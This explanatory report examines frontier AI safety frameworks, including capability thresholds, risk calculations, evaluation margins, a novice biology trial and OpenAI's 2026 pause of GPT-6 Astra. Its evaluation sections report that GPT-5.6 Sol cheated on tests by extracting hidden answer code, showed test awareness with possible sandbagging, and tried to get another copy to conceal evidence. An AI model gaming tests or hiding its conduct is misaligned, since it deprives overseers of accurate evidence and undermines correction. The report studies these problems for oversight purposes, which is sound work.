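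OpenAI's thresholds describe abilities, which a tester can look for in a laboratory. Google DeepMind's describe an outcome, so a tester also has to estimate who would use the model and how much harm they would have done without it. A model that can break into well-defended company networks has the ability in OpenAI's High threshold. But it might add too little harm to cross Google DeepMind's if the criminals who want to break in already employ people who are just as good. Anthropic's thresholds combine the two by describing the help a model gives and the damage the resulting weapon could do.

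A threshold based on outcomes is closer to what people care about, and it does not penalise an ability that turns out to be harmless. But honest testers are more likely to disagree about whether a model has crossed it, because they have to predict how attackers will behave. A developer under pressure to release a product can also choose the more convenient prediction.

Capability thresholds can be vague too. The phrase "significantly help" in Anthropic's policy, for example, did not specify how much help counts. Anterola and colleagues quote the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. In it, Anthropic conceded that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower of its two weapons thresholds. It also wrote that the upper threshold, taken literally, described help that "many models already" give. Anthropic did not treat the upper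 threshold as crossed, arguing that a literal reading missed the risks the policy was about, and said it would probably revise the text.

Anthropic's policy also no longer names in advance the tests that would show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Instead, the developer has to make a "compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the chance of individuals or small teams causing a catastrophe. This allows for evidence that nobody foresaw. But the developer makes this argument when the model is finished and the company wants to sell it, which is the situation a limit fixed in advance is supposed to avoid.

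A framework that sets no threshold for a danger doesn't require the developer to act on it. Anthropic's earlier policy mentioned cyberattacks without setting a threshold, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Testers ran two models released in April 2026 against a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to conquer. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 at first, and in 6 of 10 in a later evaluation. OpenAI classified its model as High and introduced the corresponding safeguards. Anthropic could still take precautions with Mythos Preview, the stronger model, but its policy didn't require them because it had no cyber threshold.

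One of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research is numerical. A model is at the Critical level if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months. Because this condition is met only after months of acceleration, OpenAI adds an earlier sign, an AI agent better than any human research scientist. Anterola and colleagues also base their proposed threshold on speed. They would measure the trend in AI progress and check whether a new model breaks it. They don't estimate the harm, because faster research could make many dangers worse.

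OpenAI was still applying its 2025 thresholds in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* announced the first model the company considered Critical, in cybersecurity. A few weeks earlier, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI had said that it would revise the framework and needed a broader approach.

### A line for safeguards and a line for release

A developer whose model crosses a capability threshold still has to decide whether the model is safe enough once the safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum found that frameworks typically use a second threshold for this decision. Crossing the capability threshold triggers closer assessment and stronger safeguards. The developer then compares the remaining risk with the second threshold to determine whether it may release the model or train it further.

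In the terms used for Dutch levees, the capability threshold is a trigger and the limit on remaining risk is a floor. Developers have described the trigger in much more detail than the floor. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group judges what is sufficient by considering how capable the model is, how well the safeguards work and how much risk other companies' models already create. The group then makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides under the oversight of a board committee. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether executives were right to think a risk sufficiently small than to check whether a model passed a stated test.

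OpenAI has since moved this decision to earlier stages of a model's life. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should not continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, without structured safety documentation. Ideally, this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power use such arguments, but OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI. By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and another before release to customers.

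This change matters because a limit that applies only at release does not address theft of the model or harm it does during training. The change also means the developer must judge a model with less evidence of how it will behave, so OpenAI relies more on isolating the model during training.

### What governments ask for

In May 2024, companies at a summit in Seoul adopted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. The commitment describes a limit on risk, but most companies set limits on capabilities. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2025 count by METR, an AI research organisation, covering twelve published policies. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting release, and eight for halting development.

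The Seoul commitments are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act puts legal duties on developers of the most capable models. A code of practice describes how they can comply. Developers who sign it commit to writing a safety framework that states when they would consider a risk unacceptable.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to mitigate catastrophic risks. According to Anterola and colleagues, both laws define these as risks of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars. A cyberattack that caused $20 billion in damage would be catastrophic under both laws but fall below OpenAI's threshold, although OpenAI says its other safety measures also deal with smaller harms.

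The Californian law sets no limit on how capable a model may be. Anterola and colleagues point out that it penalises a developer for failing to follow its own framework, but not for missing a standard shared by all companies. The penalty makes a published promise harder to ignore, which any bright line needs. But it also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague, because a company that sets itself a strict and precise limit is easier to penalise than one that promises appropriate measures.

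### Why not limit computing power?

A legislator might prefer to limit training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, because it is easy to measure and developers can estimate it before training starts. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable. However, the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls compute an imperfect proxy, because better methods can produce a dangerous model with less compute than people expected. A limit on compute would miss that model, and it would also catch larger models that can do nothing dangerous. The forum considers compute useful at best as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

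A limit on risk itself, such as a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths, is at the other extreme. Aviation regulators set such limits because they have data on failures and understand how aircraft break down. Nobody has comparable data for AI models. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because capabilities are more closely tied to danger than compute is and are easier to measure than risk.

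OpenAI has since suggested that limits shared by all developers use perplexity, combined with other tests, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Roughly, a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Like compute, it yields a single number and doesn't depend on guessing which dangerous ability will appear next. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. As a trigger, perplexity therefore shares the main fault of compute. It is also harder to audit, because outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values, which come from the company's internal code.

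### Setting the level

An author who has chosen the ability still has to decide how much of it is too much. In 2024, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended using risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds. The developer first decides how much harm would be acceptable, then works out what ability would cause that much. Anterola and colleagues apply this to misuse with a simple formula:

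expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without the model, and the difference is the harm the model adds. Suppose that criminals make 100 attempts a year to shut down hospital networks, that 1 per cent succeed, and that each success costs $200 million. A new model would attract more criminals and make them more effective, so there would be 150 attempts and 2 per cent would succeed:

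without the model: 100 × 0.01 × $200 million = $200 million

with the model: 150 × 0.02 × $200 million = $600 million

The model adds $400 million of harm a year. If safeguards prevent 80 per cent of this, $80 million remains, which is below a limit of $100 million.

Now suppose that, even with the safeguards, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year that someone uses the model to cause a $50 billion disaster:

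$80 million + 0.001 × $50 billion = $130 million

The model now fails. If the chance were 1 in 10,000, the total would be $85 million and the model would pass. A few years without a disaster wouldn't show which of the two probabilities was right. The decision depends on the estimate with the least evidence behind it, as it did for the solvent firm.

The same calculation can start from the limit and find the highest success rate it allows. If we leave aside the rare disaster and assume that the model raises the number of attempts to 150 whatever the success rate, each percentage point of success costs $300 million a year. The limit allows $100 million on top of the present $200 million, so without safeguards the success rate may not rise above its current 1 per cent. With safeguards that remove 80 per cent of the added harm, the model could add $500 million before that reduction, which corresponds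 to a success rate of about 2.3 per cent.

This gives the author both lines that the Frontier Model Forum describes. A model that raises the success rate above 1 per cent needs these safeguards, and one that raises it above 2.3 per cent is too dangerous even with them. The author still has to find out which test score corresponds to a 2.3 per cent success rate among real criminals, which no formula can supply.

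Anterola and colleagues apply the method to cyberattacks. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. On their assumptions, a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year if anyone could use it over the internet. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what it would be with open access, for example by admitting only customers whose identity it had checked and whose use it monitored.

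The $1 billion comes from the Californian law, which counts the damage from one incident, whereas the $68 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes, so the two are only loosely comparable. About 73 per cent of the yearly total comes from phishing, simple malware and similar attacks, against which AI may also help defenders. If AI defences cancelled all of that, about $18 billion would remain. Anterola and colleagues say most of their inputs are their own illustrative assumptions, including the figures for how much each kind of restricted access reduces harm. They make a strong claim only about open public access, where the added harm exceeds $1 billion even if cybercrime costs just $100 billion. That result still depends on how much help they assume the model gives.

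Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold that would require stricter safeguards as soon as a model completes the entire 32-step attack on the simulated network within a fixed computing budget, without using these sums. No model had done so before 2026, and people will argue less about a limit of zero than about whether the limit should be 5 or 10 per cent. The rule has to specify the budget because models get further with more computation. Anterola and colleagues apply the rule to the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the observed success rate, to stop a single lucky run from triggering it. But with the kind of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero after one success, so a single run would still be enough.

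For biological weapons, they found the evidence too thin to propose any number. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. An attacker has to succeed at each stage, so the chances multiply. Take an invented attack with four stages whose chances of success are 50, 10, 5 and 20 per cent:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

If the first stage is planning, a model that gave perfect advice on it would raise the overall chance of success to only 1 in 1,000. If the model also coached the attacker through the laboratory work in the third stage, and raised the chance of success there from 5 to 50 per cent, the overall chance would be 1 in 100. Most existing tests measure knowledge and planning. Experts have not agreed on tests for the later, practical stages, where help could matter most, so developers know least about those stages.

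Multiplying can also make an attack look harder than it is if it counts only one way to complete each stage. If there are two independent ways to complete the second stage, each with a 10 per cent chance, the stage succeeds 19 per cent of the time rather than 10. Anterola and colleagues also give no figures for the number of attempts or the casualties from an attack, so their formula for biology shows which evidence is missing but does not yet produce a threshold.

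### Objections to the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025) gave the developers' documents low scores and criticised their commitments as vague. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's 2025 text does not specify the safeguards for Critical models or detail its tests. A developer can reply that nobody yet knows how to measure these dangers precisely, and that a detailed rule written too early would soon be wrong, as the American food law on carcinogens was. Karnofsky expected companies to try out different tests and safeguards before regulators turned the best ones into rules.

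This is a good reason to leave the tests open to revision. It is a weaker reason to be vague about who can stop a release, what evidence they need and what must happen before work resumes, because a company can settle those points without knowing any more biology.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, has criticized the frameworks as unreasonably confident. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi similarly thinks OpenAI is wrong to expect several layers of ordinary safeguards to be enough for High models and probably even for Critical ones. He also objects that the framework covers only dangers that someone has named and can measure. An if-then commitment relies on its drafters to foresee the danger, on testers to notice the ability in time, and on engineers to have a safeguard that works. If any of them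 fails, the developer may cause a disaster even while keeping its promise.

OpenAI's framework treats a test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it lists further dangers to study, such as models that deliberately do badly in tests. A developer can also leave a safety margin by acting well before a model reaches the threshold. But a margin doesn't help against a danger that nobody has listed, and the framework's requirement that a danger be measurable excludes some that may be serious. To guard against both kinds of danger, a developer would need precautions that don't depend on a test result, such as isolating every new model during training.

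The sharpest disagreement is over whether to count only marginal risk, the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. A sensible reason to do so is that if criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model, restricting a similar one inconveniences honest customers and stops few attacks. However, every new model changes what people can already do, and the Frontier Model Forum warns of "risk creep", in which many small increases in risk add up to a large one.

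Suppose each model may add at most $100 million in expected harm, and five developers in turn release models that each add $80 million. If each developer measures added harm from the situation just before its own release, all five models pass, and together they add $400 million. If they all measure from the situation in 2023, the second model brings the total to $160 million and fails, although it is no more dangerous than the first. A fixed baseline limits the total but favours whoever releases first. It can also hold back careful companies' models while careless companies release theirs.

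In the forum's 2025 survey, most developers left some room to change their commitments. Anthropic first assessed a model against a fixed 2023 baseline but could reconsider its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Google said that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI measures how much a model helps with weapons against the tools available in 2021, but it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model with weaker protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer.

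The last condition may not prevent safeguards from gradually weakening. If a rival's safeguards stop 40 per cent of the added harm, a company whose safeguards stop 80 per cent could reduce that to 50 and still be more protective than the rival. The next company could then compare itself with either of them. The condition about overall risk would prevent this if an independent party checked it, but OpenAI makes that assessment itself.

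A minimum standard for all developers would remove much of the pressure to follow the least careful developer. Anterola and colleagues propose such minimums for that reason, but note that no existing body can compel the necessary audits across companies and punish companies that fall short. OpenAI's leaders also called for shared standards in their proposal on perplexity, arguing that cautious companies would no longer be at a disadvantage. According to InfoCom, the leaders did not specify how to enforce the limits or what role governments might play.

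## Judging whether a model has crossed the threshold

A tester can count how many virology questions a model answers correctly, but the thresholds in the frameworks describe something harder to observe, such as whether a person with basic training could make a weapon with the model's help. Somebody has to infer that ability from the score. A developer that overestimates it adds safeguards the model does not need, and one that underestimates it may release a dangerous model without any.

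### Why a score is indirect evidence

A model's score depends partly on elicitation, which is testers' efforts to bring out its full ability. They might give it tools, more computing time or better instructions, or undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI did the last of these with gpt-oss, a model it was preparing to publish in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that the version meant for release scored zero on a set of open-ended biology questions because it refused to answer them, so the score didn't measure how much biology it knew. After OpenAI retrained it to comply and to do better at biology, it beat the human experts' score.

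METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that only seven of twelve published policies commit to bringing out a model's full capabilities. Someone who reads that a model did badly on a dangerous task should therefore ask what the testers did to help it succeed.

Most tests also use proxies, which are safer or simpler tasks that stand in for the real one. The Virology Capabilities Test, for example, has 322 questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22 per cent on portions of it, novices with a model's help scored 28 per cent, and the latest models scored 55 to 61 per cent on their own. The novices missed much of what the models could have told them. The 28 per cent figure is more relevant to a threshold about helping novices, but it still comes from answering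 questions, not laboratory work.

Easy proxies can help to rule out a danger only while models fail them. Once the benchmarks became saturated, meaning that models did so well on them that a high score gave testers little information, developers could no longer point to such tests as evidence that a model was safe. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on questions in their own specialities, according to an essay by one of the organisers of a laboratory trial (METR, 2026).

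A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. It might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or hide conduct that would worry the testers. METR (2026) observed "substantial situational awareness" in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the test environment. Such awareness makes a low score harder to interpret because the model may have failed on purpose, although METR's observation does not show that Sol was hiding an ability.

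For these reasons, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) advises developers to combine several tests and other sources of evidence before they decide. It acknowledges that nobody yet knows which combination is enough.

### Leaving a margin

A developer can allow for some of this error with a safety margin, a gap between the level that triggers action and the level it believes to be dangerous. The margin also has to cover any capability a model gains between tests. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, addressed this by requiring testers to examine a model again each time its training compute had grown by a set factor.

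Suppose developers test a model each time its compute grows fourfold, and a test shows that the model would need at least six times its present compute to become dangerous. At the next test, it will still be short of that point by a factor of at least 1.5. If the first test could show only a threefold margin, the model might become dangerous before the next test without anyone knowing. The margin therefore has to be larger than the growth allowed between tests. Developers also need to retest after a set number of months, even if compute has not grown fourfold, because engineers can make a finished model more capable by giving it better tools.

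Nine of the twelve policies METR counted as of December 2025 said when or how often the developer would test its models. They typically called for tests during training, before release and after release. The European Union's code of practice asks developers to define several tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, so that there is always another tier to prepare for. Several companies' frameworks also have tiers, and the Frontier Model Forum says these trigger action well before the risk becomes intolerable. Microsoft's framework has four levels, and a model reaches the second by giving some help to someone who already has a doctorate in the relevant field.

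The policy Anthropic followed in 2025 created a safety margin by putting the burden of proof on the developer. It required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" it. A model that testers had not finished examining was therefore treated as possibly dangerous. The 2026 version keeps the burden on the developer but no longer names the tests in advance.

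Outside testers can use margins too. After examining OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking, METR concluded that further small improvements to similar models were also unlikely to pose risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves without permission. When OpenAI later produced GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR mainly had to check that it was an improvement of this kind. METR estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate was 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350, which was in line with the trend. A conclusion that covers future models saves a great deal of work, but it is valid only while progress stays gradual.

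### What a negative result leaves

Suppose a developer believes, from its experience with earlier models, that there is a 20 per cent chance that its new model has a dangerous capability. Its test gives a warning for 80 per cent of the models that have the capability, and a false alarm for 10 per cent of those that lack it. Out of 1,000 models in this position, the results would be:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
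|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Lacks the capability | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 240 | 760 | 1,000 |

If the test gives no warning, the new model is like one of the 760, and 40 of those have the capability:

40 ÷ 760 ≈ 0.053, or about 5 per cent

Whether 5 per cent is low enough depends on what each mistake would cost. Say that needless safeguards cost 1 and that missing the capability costs 50. If p is the probability that the model has the capability, the expected costs are:

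no safeguards: 50 × p

safeguards: 1 × (1 − p)

The two are equal when p is 1/51, or about 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, going without safeguards costs about 2.6 on average and adding them costs about 0.95, so the developer should add them despite the negative result. (This assumes that the safeguards work perfectly. If they prevented only 80 per cent of the loss, the break-even point would rise to about 2.4 per cent and the decision would stay the same.)

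In this example, the developer would have added safeguards whatever the test result, because the probability that the model had the capability was above 2 per cent before the test and would have been about 67 per cent after a positive result. For a negative result to change the decision, the test would have to detect about 93 per cent of models with the capability.

It could also run a second test. If that test had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first's, two negative results would lower the probability to about 1.2 per cent. But two tests often miss a capability for the same reason, such as testers giving the model poor tools or the model holding back both times. The second result then adds little, and the probability stays close to 5 per cent.

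Testing earlier also helps. If the developer had started from a probability below about 8 per cent, one negative result from the original test would have been enough. This is another reason for a safety margin. A developer can rely on an imperfect test while a model is probably well short of the line, but the same result from that test may not be enough once the model is probably close to it.

Developers in this position say that they "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. Under this standard, they add safeguards unless tests make the capability sufficiently unlikely, rather than waiting for a test to find it. No test detects everything, so nobody could meet the standard if it were taken literally. Developers need to set a probability low enough to count as ruling the capability out, such as the 2 per cent in the example, but those who use the phrase rarely state one. The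 standard also leads to unnecessary safeguards. Of the 760 models without a warning, 720 would carry safeguards they didn't need, and cautious systems would refuse to answer some biologists' harmless questions.

### Two precautionary activations

Anthropic acted on this standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a stricter set of safeguards than it had used for any earlier model. The threshold concerned a model's ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Anthropic had judged its previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the threshold for the ordinary safeguards. But that model had improved on some proxy tasks for biological weapons, so Anthropic decided to apply the stricter safeguards to its next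 most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they were needed and expected to need practice in running them.

Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the proxy tasks. Some outside experts who tried to misuse it reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic wrote that it "could not rule out the need" for the higher level, though it did rule out needing the level above that. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, also improved but did not come near the threshold.

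The safeguards included separate AI models that screened conversations and blocked a narrow range of help with biological weapons. Anthropic also began to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights, which made the weights harder to steal because they are a very large file.

Anthropic's account leaves it unclear whether the company had to apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for any model that Anthropic had not shown to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and by its own description Anthropic had not shown this for Claude Opus 4. Yet it also described the decision as proactive, which the policy allowed but did not require. Anthropic said it would continue testing and might remove the safeguards if it found that the model had not crossed the threshold. The distinction matters to outsiders because a company can drop a voluntary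 precaution more easily than a required one.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can use a web browser and other software to carry out tasks. In the system card, OpenAI said it would treat the launch as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quotes a member of OpenAI's staff who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. These included refusing suspicious requests and sending some of them to experts for review. OpenAI later gave gpt-5-thinking the same designation.

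Both companies could be cautious because the safeguards still let them release their models. Anthropic expected its screening to add only moderate computing costs. The standard is much harder to follow when the required response is to stop. If a halt cost five times as much as the safeguards in the worked example, the loss from missing the capability would be only 10 times the loss from a needless halt, and the break-even point would rise from 2 per cent to about 9 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent chance that the model has the capability would then justify safeguards but not a halt.

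### Testing the worst case against a line

Safeguards of this kind do not protect an open-weight model, because anyone can download it and retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore estimated how dangerous an attacker could make it by training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks. The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

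Wallace and colleagues then compared the retrained gpt-oss with a fixed line, OpenAI's High threshold, indirectly by testing it against o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below High. The retrained model did worse than o3 on OpenAI's own tests taken together. In biology, it beat o3 on one of these tests, by a single point, and lost on the others. It did about as well as o3 on further biology tests from SecureBio, a non-profit. The researchers also concluded that it might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available in open-weight models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

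The study is a good example of strong elicitation because it tested what a capable attacker could turn the model into, not just the version OpenAI planned to release. Its conclusion about the High threshold is less secure. Being below o3 is reassuring only if o3 was itself comfortably below High, and OpenAI had just treated ChatGPT agent as High without being sure that it was. The researchers also set limits on the worst case they considered. A government could spend more than they assumed, and someone may find a better way to retrain the model after its release.

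The comparison with other open-weight models has a different weakness, which the researchers point out. They did not retrain those models to be dangerous, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The harm that gpt-oss adds may therefore be even smaller than the researchers estimated, but only because the models already available are more dangerous than their scores indicate.

### A trial with real novices

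The most direct way to find out whether a model helps novices is to give it to some of them. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a study of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, conducted in the summer of 2025. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together represent the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The study randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Before being assigned, all participants received four hours of training in using such models, but their only laboratory training was in safety.

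Four of the participants with access to the models (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, as did five of those without access (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, so the trial found no sign that the models helped people finish the whole sequence.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they saw, they calculated that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent. By the earlier calculation, with a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, a negative result would lower a 20 per cent probability of such a doubling only to about 14 per cent. The trial had a better chance, 73 per cent, of detecting a tripling of the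 odds, and a negative result would lower a 20 per cent probability of that to about 7 per cent.

Other results from the trial point to a modest benefit. Participants with the models succeeded more often on four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that having the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, which spans a small disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

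The trial also measured how well people used the models, which varied a great deal. Two in five participants with access never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong. Those who used the models more did no better at the one task where the researchers could check this, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A determined attacker might learn to get more out of a model and would probably have longer than eight weeks. Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed an attacker with funding and up to a year. But the participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain any materials, while many attackers would have serious difficulty getting either. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results as a worst-case estimate.

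Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) give a more specific reason for caution in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They went back through the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given wrong advice. In one task, the original study had counted 56 people with model access as having asked for the right materials. Only 29 of them had used a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41 per cent, rather than the 21 per cent the original count implies. The others might also have been clumsier in the laboratory, so nobody can know how they would have done with better advice. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions, so a new trial might find a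 larger effect.

By the time a trial like this produces results, developers have moved on to other models. According to METR's essay, four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. Organising it took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, while a company often has only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The essay proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are still a good guide. In the meantime a developer would accept some extra risk, which makes sense only if it can tighten a model's safeguards after release, and it can't do that with an open-weight model. The essay also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, since good ones take months to develop.

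Even with a clear trial result, a developer would still have to estimate what it means for risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a future trial in which models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A developer that wants to base its threshold on expected harm needs an estimate of outbreak risk as well as the trial result, and no laboratory trial can provide that estimate.

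### Three readings of one model

Software tests avoid many of these difficulties, because a computer can run them quickly and score them automatically. In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol with such tests and found that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

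How much this matters depends on how testers score it. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. If the testers count cheating as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent. If they count it as success, the rate is 70 per cent, and if they leave those four tasks out, it is 50 per cent. METR did the same with its real data and got these time horizons:

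| Treatment of cheating | Estimate in hours | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Counted as success | over 270 | not reported |

A task of 11,400 hours would take a person working full time more than five years. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it did not do. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which made the interval so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

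METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself. (OpenAI's Critical designation of GPT-6 Astra in September was for cybersecurity.) METR relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. In the terms of the worked example, METR had a low starting probability and a test that barely changed it. This method is reasonable for a model that follows the trend, but it would work badly for one that broke away from it, which is the kind of model for which a Critical threshold matters most.

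METR found some reassurance in the fact that the model cheated fairly openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported other incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR took this as a sign that OpenAI would probably also catch worse tendencies. By the same reasoning, it said that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. An outside tester with access only to the finished model could not tell such a model from one that was really safer. METR says it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell the difference.

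METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says that it changed none of its conclusions as a result, and that both sides understood the review to be about confidential information. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on nonpublic information, and METR advises readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

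## What developers did when thresholds were reached

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI could add safeguards and still release models they treated as possibly dangerous. A bright line is harder to respect when it requires a company to stop work it badly wants to finish. OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026, when a model came close to the highest level in its framework.

### Astra and the Critical level

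OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal evaluations and expert assessments.

OpenAI's finding about Astra's cyber capabilities was preliminary, and the company had not yet classified the model as Critical, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It still paused all Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, tighter limits on network access and better protection of the model's weights. Work that met the requirements continued.

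On 18 August OpenAI disclosed a wider slowdown. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. Many Astra workloads were waiting for engineers to move them to safer systems.

On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release, which began within days. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

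The table compares these steps with the framework of April 2025.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | What the framework required |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Paused Astra work that fell short of new security requirements | If Astra had reached the Critical level, a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause and kept the largest run on hold | The same |
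| 1 September | Declared the level met and judged the safeguards sufficient | Safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk, during development as well as at release |
| Early September | Released Astra, with the strongest cyber functions for a few testers | The same |

OpenAI acted on 7 August without waiting for proof, earlier than a literal reading of the framework required, but it paused only part of the work. If "cannot rule out" counts as reaching the level, the framework required a halt. OpenAI could answer that its new security requirements counted as the framework's safeguards, so only work that didn't meet them had to stop. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

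That reading is reasonable, but it left every decision with OpenAI. The company wrote the requirements, decided which work met them and, 25 days after its first warning, concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. It had promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to evaluate the model before release. They could supply evidence, but the framework gave OpenAI's management the final decision.

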